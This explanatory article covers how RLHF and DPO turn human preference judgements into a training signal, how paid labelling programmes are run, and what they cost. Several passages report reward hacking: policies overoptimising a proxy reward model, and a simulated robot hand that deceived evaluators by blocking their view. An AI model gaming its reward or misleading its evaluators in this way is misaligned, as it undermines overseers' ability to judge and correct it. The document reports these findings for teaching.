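# Paid Raters or End Users: Sources of Human Feedback for Training Language Models, and the Problem of Scaling Up Labelling

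## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. This last step is an example of reinforcement fine-tuning, which means training a model further so that its answers earn a higher reward. Companies use RLHF and methods derived from it to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

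Judgements of which answers are good can come from raters, end users or programs. A rater is a person whom the developer pays to judge answers under written instructions. An end user uses the product for their own purposes and occasionally presses a thumbs-up or picks between two answers. A program can be another language model standing in for a person, or an automatic check such as a unit test for code. Training uses all three kinds of judgement in almost the same way, because a preference pair (two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better) has the same form whoever or whatever marked it.

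Three early papers developed the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people to choose between video clips one or two seconds long. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to instructions of all kinds and produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. These models are obsolete, but InstructGPT is still a good worked example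 because its developers published details that companies now mostly keep private.

### From predicting text to imitating good answers

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of writing. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an objective mismatch, because predicting text well is a different goal from doing what a particular user wants. Developers can't simply train on the user's goal, since for many requests, such as the paper's example of asking for something funny, nobody can write that goal down as a formula.

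Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Imitation gets a model most of the way to behaving like an assistant, but a person has to write each example, and the model never sees a bad answer marked as bad. Comparing two answers takes less effort than writing one. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

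### Comparisons and the reward model

The developer next samples several answers to each prompt and asks raters to rank them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36. Pairs from the same ranking contain much of the same information, so a count of pairs can overstate how much independent judgement a dataset holds. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass, and they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

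The comparisons train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from the supervised model, replacing the final layer with one that produces a score. What links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

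where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose the first answer scores 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the formula implies a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would imply exactly the same, because only the difference counts. A gap of 0 means a coin toss and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

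−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. If many raters saw equivalent pairs and split 73 to 27, the average loss would be lowest when the gap between the two scores was about 1. The reward model therefore learns a smaller gap when raters disagree more.

Lambert argues that the formula's justification depends on people having stable and consistent preferences, while real preferences shift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and are sometimes circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula also reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone and length to a single number. Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for mistakes, which people make even on easy comparisons, by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The resulting reward models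 still predict choices fairly well. Those of Ouyang and colleagues matched 72.4% of the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. Raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for more accurate predictions.

### Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty

In the final stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), with 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Once trained on a limited set of human judgements, a reward model can score any number of new answers. Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a separate reward model reduced the human involvement their agents needed by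 roughly a factor of a thousand.

The policy does not maximise the score alone. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the supervised model it started from, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The second term is the drift penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, that answer loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points. The average of this log ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

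### Direct preference optimization

Running this last stage is awkward, since it keeps several large models in memory and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it. For any reward function, the penalised objective has an exact best policy: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The same equation also works in reverse. Given a policy, it yields the reward for which that policy would be optimal, namely β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. Substituting into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

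−log σ( β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ).

The policy now trains directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, a 73% preference for the chosen answer means its odds relative to the rejected one are about 22,000 times what they were in the starting model. The change at each token can be small because the odds of a whole answer multiply across its tokens, so a 5% shift at each of 200 tokens is about enough.

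DPO reduces computing and engineering work by removing the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, but it doesn't reduce the labelling needed. The procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe still starts by sampling two answers per prompt and having people mark the better one. They add that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets, but a judge had to label the answers in those too.

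### Why judgements go out of date

Preference pairs record raters' judgements of answers from whichever model wrote them. As training changes the model, it can start writing answers unlike any the raters saw. On-policy data, meaning judgements of answers written by the current model or a very recent version of it, corrects for this. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback during training.

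Human feedback is expensive and slow to collect, so DPO datasets are typically fixed in advance, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). Researchers who want to measure the value of fresh data therefore tend to use a reward model instead of human raters. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used this approach to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers against those of a reference model.

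| Training | Win rate, GPT-4-1106 as judge | Win rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| DPO on answers from the starting model only | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| DPO, answers refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO, answers refreshed every step | 83.1% | 60.1% |

The size of the gain depends on the judge, and no people took part in the scoring, but the gap between stale and fresh answers is large whichever judge is used. Refreshing the answers every ten steps worked almost as well as refreshing them constantly, but over the 1,500 steps of this training run it would still require up to 150 rounds of new judgements, a pace much easier for software to keep up than for a team of raters.

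Freshness may not explain every such gap. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version that first trains a separate preference model on the same pairs and then uses it to label new answers. The iterative version performed better, although both relied on the same human judgements. They attribute this to the separate model extracting preferences from the data more accurately than the policy does implicitly. When they used the separate model to supply graded labels for the original pairs, they came close to the iterative results with about 42% less training time. In Meta's experiment, the same reward model labelled both the stale and the fresh answers, so freshness is the likelier cause there. The best mix may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always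 the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the kind of answers a model benefits from comparing depends on the stage of alignment.

End users react to the currently deployed model, so their judgements are automatically on-policy, at least until the next version ships.

### Why an optimised proxy gets exploited

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and optimising a policy hard against it exposes the differences between the two. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained policies against one reward model with varying strength. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

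Measuring overoptimization with human labels would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(a − bd), with constants a and b fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, of the form d(a − b log d).

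Selection on noise is part of the mechanism. If the errors in the proxy's scores vary as much as true quality does, picking high scorers delivers only half of the apparent gain. Such noise would slow the true gain but never reverse it. Since the true-quality curves do turn down, Gao and colleagues infer that the proxy has a further flaw, such as errors that grow on unfamiliar outputs.

In their experiments, the drift penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

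More labels help, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons and steady improvement above that. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Taken at face value, this means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by about 40%. Their experiments over that range rule out growth in proportion to M, but for the smallest reward model they barely distinguish the square root of log M from log M. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the experiments reweighted or selected sampled answers without training a policy, so the exact curve for human raters is still unknown.

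Even with better reward models, a language model in training could still exploit the mistakes of the people who judge it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because evaluators watching a flat image could not tell the difference. The reward model had correctly captured their approval, but they had approved the wrong behaviour. With text, the gap between what raters approve and what is wanted can be subtler. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written most of the prompts they judged, and could only guess what the person who wrote each prompt had wanted.

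## Running a paid labelling programme

A rater who marks one answer as better may be reporting what the developer would prefer, what is true, or what the public wants. These can differ, so the developer has to decide which one it is paying for before it hires raters.

### What a rater's judgement is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three purposes that raters' judgments can serve. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong. Under *evidence*, raters provide information the designers may lack, such as the right dose of a medicine or what a community finds offensive. Under *authority*, raters' choices bind the designers because the raters are a randomly chosen, representative group of the public, much as a legislature's vote binds people who would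 have voted the other way.

| Purpose | Whom to recruit | Sample question | How to check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | See whether raters agree |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Agreement is a poor test, since the community may be split |
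| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers |

Coyne would use extension for an assistant's tone, which is largely up to the company, and authority for whether it should take sides in a political controversy. A programme that mixes purposes can fail to achieve them. For example, if a company recruits a cross-section of the public and then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff, the sample no longer represents the public. Coyne therefore recommends splitting labelling into separate questions, each with its own raters and checks, but concedes that this doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting answers.

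InstructGPT was a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence. Coyne's examples of authority come from research on how to weight different groups of raters.

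### Choosing raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups where they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The team's small size made close communication easier, but its membership was demographically narrow. Of the 19 members who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

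For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues hired more raters from the same vendors without screening them. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, and the screened raters 72.6%. Selecting raters who agreed with the researchers evidently did not make for more agreement within the group.

Meta set four entry tests for the raters of Llama 2, a model it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that candidates first spent 50 minutes on grammar, reading comprehension and writing. They then had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of 42 questions, many of them about sensitive topics, and match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26 of another 31. Finally, they wrote answers to at least six prompts. The middle two tests select people who judge as Meta's staff would, so this programme too mostly extended its staff's judgement.

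A more recent programme relied on specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia commissioned from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters working in any of 13 languages other than English had to be fluent in that language. These credentials are suited to judging facts. The work was also spread across far more people than at OpenAI. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 training prompts, or some 800 each, while the finished HelpSteer3 dataset contains only about 20 to 30 judgements per rater. OpenAI used a shared chat room for difficult cases, which is much harder to run for thousands of people who each do so little.

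### Writing the instructions

Raters need instructions for cases where good qualities conflict. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training a model to refuse requests raised design questions that they left for later. In the evaluations, raters could still favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

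Coyne criticises these instructions for telling raters to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose standard applies, and suggests that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement between raters across the field. The criticism is only partly fair, because the instructions define all three words at length, with examples. Raters knew what "harmless" covered but were less likely to know whether to judge a doubtful case by OpenAI's view, their own or the public's.

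Raters can't answer some questions well, however carefully the developer words them. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking whether an answer was potentially harmful, because raters had to speculate about how somebody would use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class. Clear instructions can also have side effects. The researchers told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

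Later instructions added rules for particular kinds of work. HelpSteer3's raters marked down answers in the wrong language and checked whether code had enough comments and followed established style. According to Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, guidelines generally improve label quality, but raters may anchor on the examples in them, so the developer needs to choose those examples carefully.

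### The screen and the scale

Raters can give each answer a score, for example from 1 to 5 (a rating), or put several answers to the same prompt in order (a ranking). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the choice between them the largest decision about how to collect preference data. Most developers train on rankings and may keep ratings as extra information. Raters for InstructGPT did both. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the answers on a final page. A developer who has only ratings can still build preference pairs by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

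Raters can also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Llama 2's raters had to pick a winner and then call it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Touvron and colleagues used these grades by adding a margin m to the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 0 for the weakest grade, and in between for the other two. If the chosen answer already scores 1 point higher, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The reward model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% on pairs with a significantly better answer, but only from 62.5% to 63.0% overall. The overall gain is small, but recording the grade takes only one extra click.

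The layout can also bias the choice. Kaufmann and colleagues list habits known from survey research, such as favouring the first or last option and repeatedly clicking the same option to finish sooner, but found no study measuring them in RLHF. HelpSteer3 shows little sign of a preference for one side of the screen, with an average judgement of −0.003 on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Subtler effects are harder to rule out. For example, Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

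### Who writes the prompts

Raters can write the prompts themselves, or the developer can take prompts from real users. OpenAI began with raters' prompts because its early customers rarely sent the kind of instructions it wanted to train on. When it later trained the reward model, it used about 26,600 prompts from customers and 6,600 from raters. It took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer and removed personal information from those it trained on.

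Llama 2's raters wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers to it. They knew exactly what they had meant by the prompt, and Meta could direct what they wrote, starting with simple requests and moving to harder ones as the model improved. But paid raters may not ask what users ask. Wang and colleagues instead sampled HelpSteer3's prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations, to cover a range of topics, languages and levels of difficulty.

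Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should be the one to judge the answers, since that person may favour an answer that flatters them. Separating the roles makes long conversations impractical to collect, because somebody has to read and respond to each reply while the model is running.

### One judgement or several

Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, to save money. If each rater independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, a majority of three will be right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. The same money could instead buy three or five times as many comparisons with one judgement each. Anthropic's researchers took roughly this approach in 2022, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking. Extra raters also don't help with a bias they all share.

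HelpSteer3 has three to five judgements per comparison. Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped comparisons in which even those three differed by more than two points, or in which any rater considered neither answer valid. Suppose five raters give scores of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2. The final label is 2, meaning that the second answer is better, and it does not show that two raters preferred the first.

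After this filtering, agreement was very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). This can't be compared with InstructGPT's 73%, which is how often raters agreed before any filtering. Dropping outliers makes sense if they are mistakes about facts, but if the aim is to learn what a divided public thinks, it removes some of the opinions the labels are meant to capture.

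### Sending fresh answers in batches

Raters need to keep judging answers from recent versions of the model, so large programmes collect judgements in batches. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. It drew the two answers in each comparison from different variants of the model to make them more varied.

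| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 | 159 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 | 210 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 | 259 |

More than half of the comparisons arrived in the last four weeks, as Meta added raters and existing ones became faster. As the model improved, raters more often called the two answers nearly equal, and the reward model learned less from such pairs. On test questions about helpfulness, the final reward model matched raters on 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of near-ties, where guessing would score 50%. Even so, its accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended.

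Meta used a similar routine for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference data. Some comparisons included a third answer, edited by a person, that ranked above both of the model's own. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

### Buying from a vendor

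Few developers recruit thousands of raters themselves. According to Lambert, labelling companies have more demand than they can meet, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to attract repeat business. Buyers have to book raters for mathematics or code weeks ahead, and can't easily postpone the work if their model isn't ready. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data.

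In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand and use the first weeks to correct misunderstandings, so the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches. The buyer needs a working training pipeline from the start, because the vendor can improve the labels only if it quickly hears what is wrong with them. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model. A first-time team may see no improvement and still have to keep collecting judgements on answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a finished model.

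Different vendors also produce different data. Touvron and colleagues found that model performance varied markedly depending on which vendor supplied the example answers. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters mostly said that one answer was clearly better, while raters from a second company, Translated, more often chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. But the coding prompts came from the same collection, and Scale AI's raters judged those decisively too, so the age of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, although the languages might matter.

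### What is known of practice in 2025 and 2026

Companies have published less about labelling as their models have become more valuable. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers disclose, found that Anthropic's publications after 2022 omit how it selected prompts for labelling and how many human comparisons it collected. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both all of its human preference data and details of how its developers collected it. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they balance human judgements against those of other models.

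Human labelling continued in 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models. Lambert writes that developers now also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

HelpSteer3 and its predecessors are the largest recent public datasets of human preferences that Lambert knows of. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model judges answers. Both scores were about 10 percentage points higher than those of the previous best reward models. But the answers in HelpSteer3 come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so a developer training a newer model would still need judgements of that model's own answers.

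### How faults show

Low agreement is the easiest warning sign to measure, but it has several possible causes. In an early OpenAI project that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, Scale AI's raters agreed with the researchers on only 38% of choices in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task. Raters chose the best of four answers, so random guessing would have produced 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another on 60% of a small sample, which suggests that the task itself caused much of the disagreement.

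*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that disagreement depends partly on the material. In the study, 165 crowd workers in the United States classified texts, a simpler job than comparing chatbot answers. Two randomly chosen judgements were 10 percentage points more likely to conflict on texts that had also divided other people. Carelessness or poor training may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since language models agreed with the study's other human annotators more often than the crowd workers did. To tell a hard batch from a bad rater, a developer can check whether a rater disagrees with colleagues even on pairs that those colleagues find easy.

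Raters can agree closely and still have a length bias, because they may all favour the longer answer. Lambert also lists biases towards certain formatting and towards answers that begin well. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct during training than flattery. A developer can check for length bias by counting how often raters prefer the longer answer, especially where the two are otherwise close. Llama 2's answers grew from an average of 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, while the average prompt stayed under 50 tokens in every batch. That could reflect length bias, but Meta was also asking for more complex prompts and longer conversations. Touvron and colleagues did notice that when Llama 2 and ChatGPT both answered a factual question correctly, raters sometimes preferred Llama 2's answer for its style.

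Standards can drift as raters get tired, gain experience and judge each answer partly by contrast with the one before, and as developers revise their instructions. In a programme like Llama 2's, drift is easy to confuse with progress, since a rise in near-ties might mean that the answers have become more alike or that the raters have become less attentive. Developers can tell the two apart by sending out some old pairs again, because those answers haven't changed. Paying raters more may not make them more attentive. Kaufmann and colleagues cite studies in which higher wages increased the amount of labelling but not its quality.

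Raters who ask a chatbot for the answer are harder to catch. The developer then pays human rates for a machine's judgement, and may import the machine's biases, such as GPT-4's known preference for its own writing. HelpSteer3's raters could search the internet but not use language models, and had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting and added checks for bots. None of this stops a rater from reading a chatbot's verdict on another screen and giving the same answer. Agreement rates may not reveal it either, because if language models match careful annotators better than crowd workers do, a worker who cheats could look unusually reliable. Concern is widespread enough that *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from crowd workers, asked respondents whether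 they had used generative AI to fill it in.

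## What hand-labelling costs and what limits it

Four things limit how much hand-labelling a developer can do: money, calendar time, the supply of experts, and the raters' ability to judge the answers. A bigger budget eases some of these limits much more than others.

### The price of a batch

The cost of a batch, in raters' pay, is

cost = (items × hours per review × hourly pay × reviews per item) / (share of labels that are usable).

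A hypothetical batch of 50,000 comparisons, each reviewed three times, requires 150,000 reviews if no work is wasted. If generalists earn $20 an hour and spend 5 minutes on each review, the batch takes 12,500 hours and costs $250,000. If specialists earn $150 an hour and spend 30 minutes on each review, it takes 75,000 hours and costs $11.25 million. That is 45 times as much, because each review takes six times as long and each hour costs 7.5 times as much.

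Real batches include work that the developer can't use, and vendors charge more than they pay their raters. The lower rows of the table assume that the developer rejects 20% of comparisons and that the vendor charges 1.5 times its raters' pay. Both numbers are illustrative.

| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' pay, every label usable | $250,000 | $11.25 million |
| Raters' pay, 20% rejected | $312,500 | $14.06 million |
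| Developer's bill, with vendor's margin | $468,750 | $21.09 million |
| Bill per usable comparison | $9.38 | $422 |

The generalists' bill is close to the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small contract. The calculation assumes that the vendor pays raters for rejected work. If the vendor doesn't, the raters do that work unpaid.

The time per review is the hardest assumption to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review a short piece of code and write down its faults. At that pace, the specialist batch would take 125,000 hours and cost $18.75 million in pay alone. Choosing between two answers should be quicker than writing a review, but a careful rater still has to do much of the same checking for both answers.

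### What raters' time sells for

Advertised pay in late 2026 covers both of the assumed rates and goes well beyond them. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* draws on 3,988 openings that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For mathematics and science work open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour. Within a single field, the platforms' own medians differed enormously:

| Field | Best-paying platform | Worst-paying platform |
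|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of this spread comes from platforms hiring in different countries, but even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same broad kind of work. The categories also include jobs that need very different qualifications. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes October listings offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. At that rate, the specialist batch would cost $30 million before rejected work and margin.

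Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals for AI companies, says it pays an average of $86 an hour and a total of about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). That works out to about 23,000 hours of paid work a day. Expertise had already begun to push up prices by 2024, when companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label technical data (Fortune, 2024). Before that, OpenAI was criticised for outsourcing some of the labelling behind ChatGPT to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour (Fortune, 2024).

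### What laboratories spend

Few figures are available for developers' total spending. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, puts it at roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory, but Lu was writing for a recruiting company and took the number from Time magazine. It also covers all human-generated training data, including answers that people write from scratch. Still, $1 billion would pay for about 47 of the specialist batches at the full price of $21.09 million each, so the largest companies can afford even very expensive labelling.

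Vendors' revenues are of a similar order. Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024, and Contrary Research puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $450 million in October 2025. Three months later, Mercor's stated payments were $2 million a day, equivalent to $730 million a year. Either the company was growing extremely fast or the two figures measure different things, so they cannot be used together to calculate its margin.

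Lu also cites Grand View Research's estimate that the market for data collection and labelling was worth $3.77 billion in 2024 and will reach $17.1 billion by 2030. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. That forecast includes licences for private datasets and assumes that laboratories will invest as much in data as in computing. This assumption accounts for most of the gap between the two forecasts.

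### Whether people cost more than computing

Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025) that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compared the combined revenue of major labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the computing cost of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

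The two totals cover different activities. The revenues come from all of the vendors' customers and services, including Mercor's work helping employers screen job applicants. The computing costs cover only each model's final training run. They leave out experiments, failed runs and models that never became leading releases, although developers may have bought labels for those too. If this other computing cost a little over twice as much as the final runs, adding it would make the two totals equal. The list of vendors may also be incomplete, which would make labelling look cheaper than it was.

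Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, and attribute most of this growth to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. Growth of $99 million at one company can't have multiplied total spending by 88 in a year when Scale AI alone earned $870 million. The figure is probably an average of individual companies' growth rates, so it is a poor measure of the market's growth.

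Zhu and Kang also examine two models whose developers published their training costs. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to produce each example. At that price, human data would cost 28 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. Neither developer is known to have paid anything like that, and developers can also get examples from another model.

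Even at a much lower price per example, labelling would still cost more than computing in these two cases. The two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, and even the generalists' comparisons above cost $5 each in pay. A developer that hand-labels examples for a short training run can therefore spend more on people than on that run. But SkyRL-SQL's $360 computing bill doesn't include the cost of building the model it started from, and the evidence doesn't show that developers spend more on labelling than on all their computing.

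Kandpal and Raffel (2025) reached even larger multiples when they estimated the cost of paying people to write the training datasets of 64 language models from scratch. It came to 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Developers avoid this cost because they train mostly on text that people had already written for other reasons.

### The people who do the work

There isn't enough public data to count the workforce, but the Communications Workers of America (CWA) thinks that developers of the largest models probably rely on tens of thousands of people. Mercor told Fortune that it alone hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Most raters work for vendors, some of which subcontract to other firms. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, uses at least seven staffing firms, so people doing similar work can have different employers and benefits.

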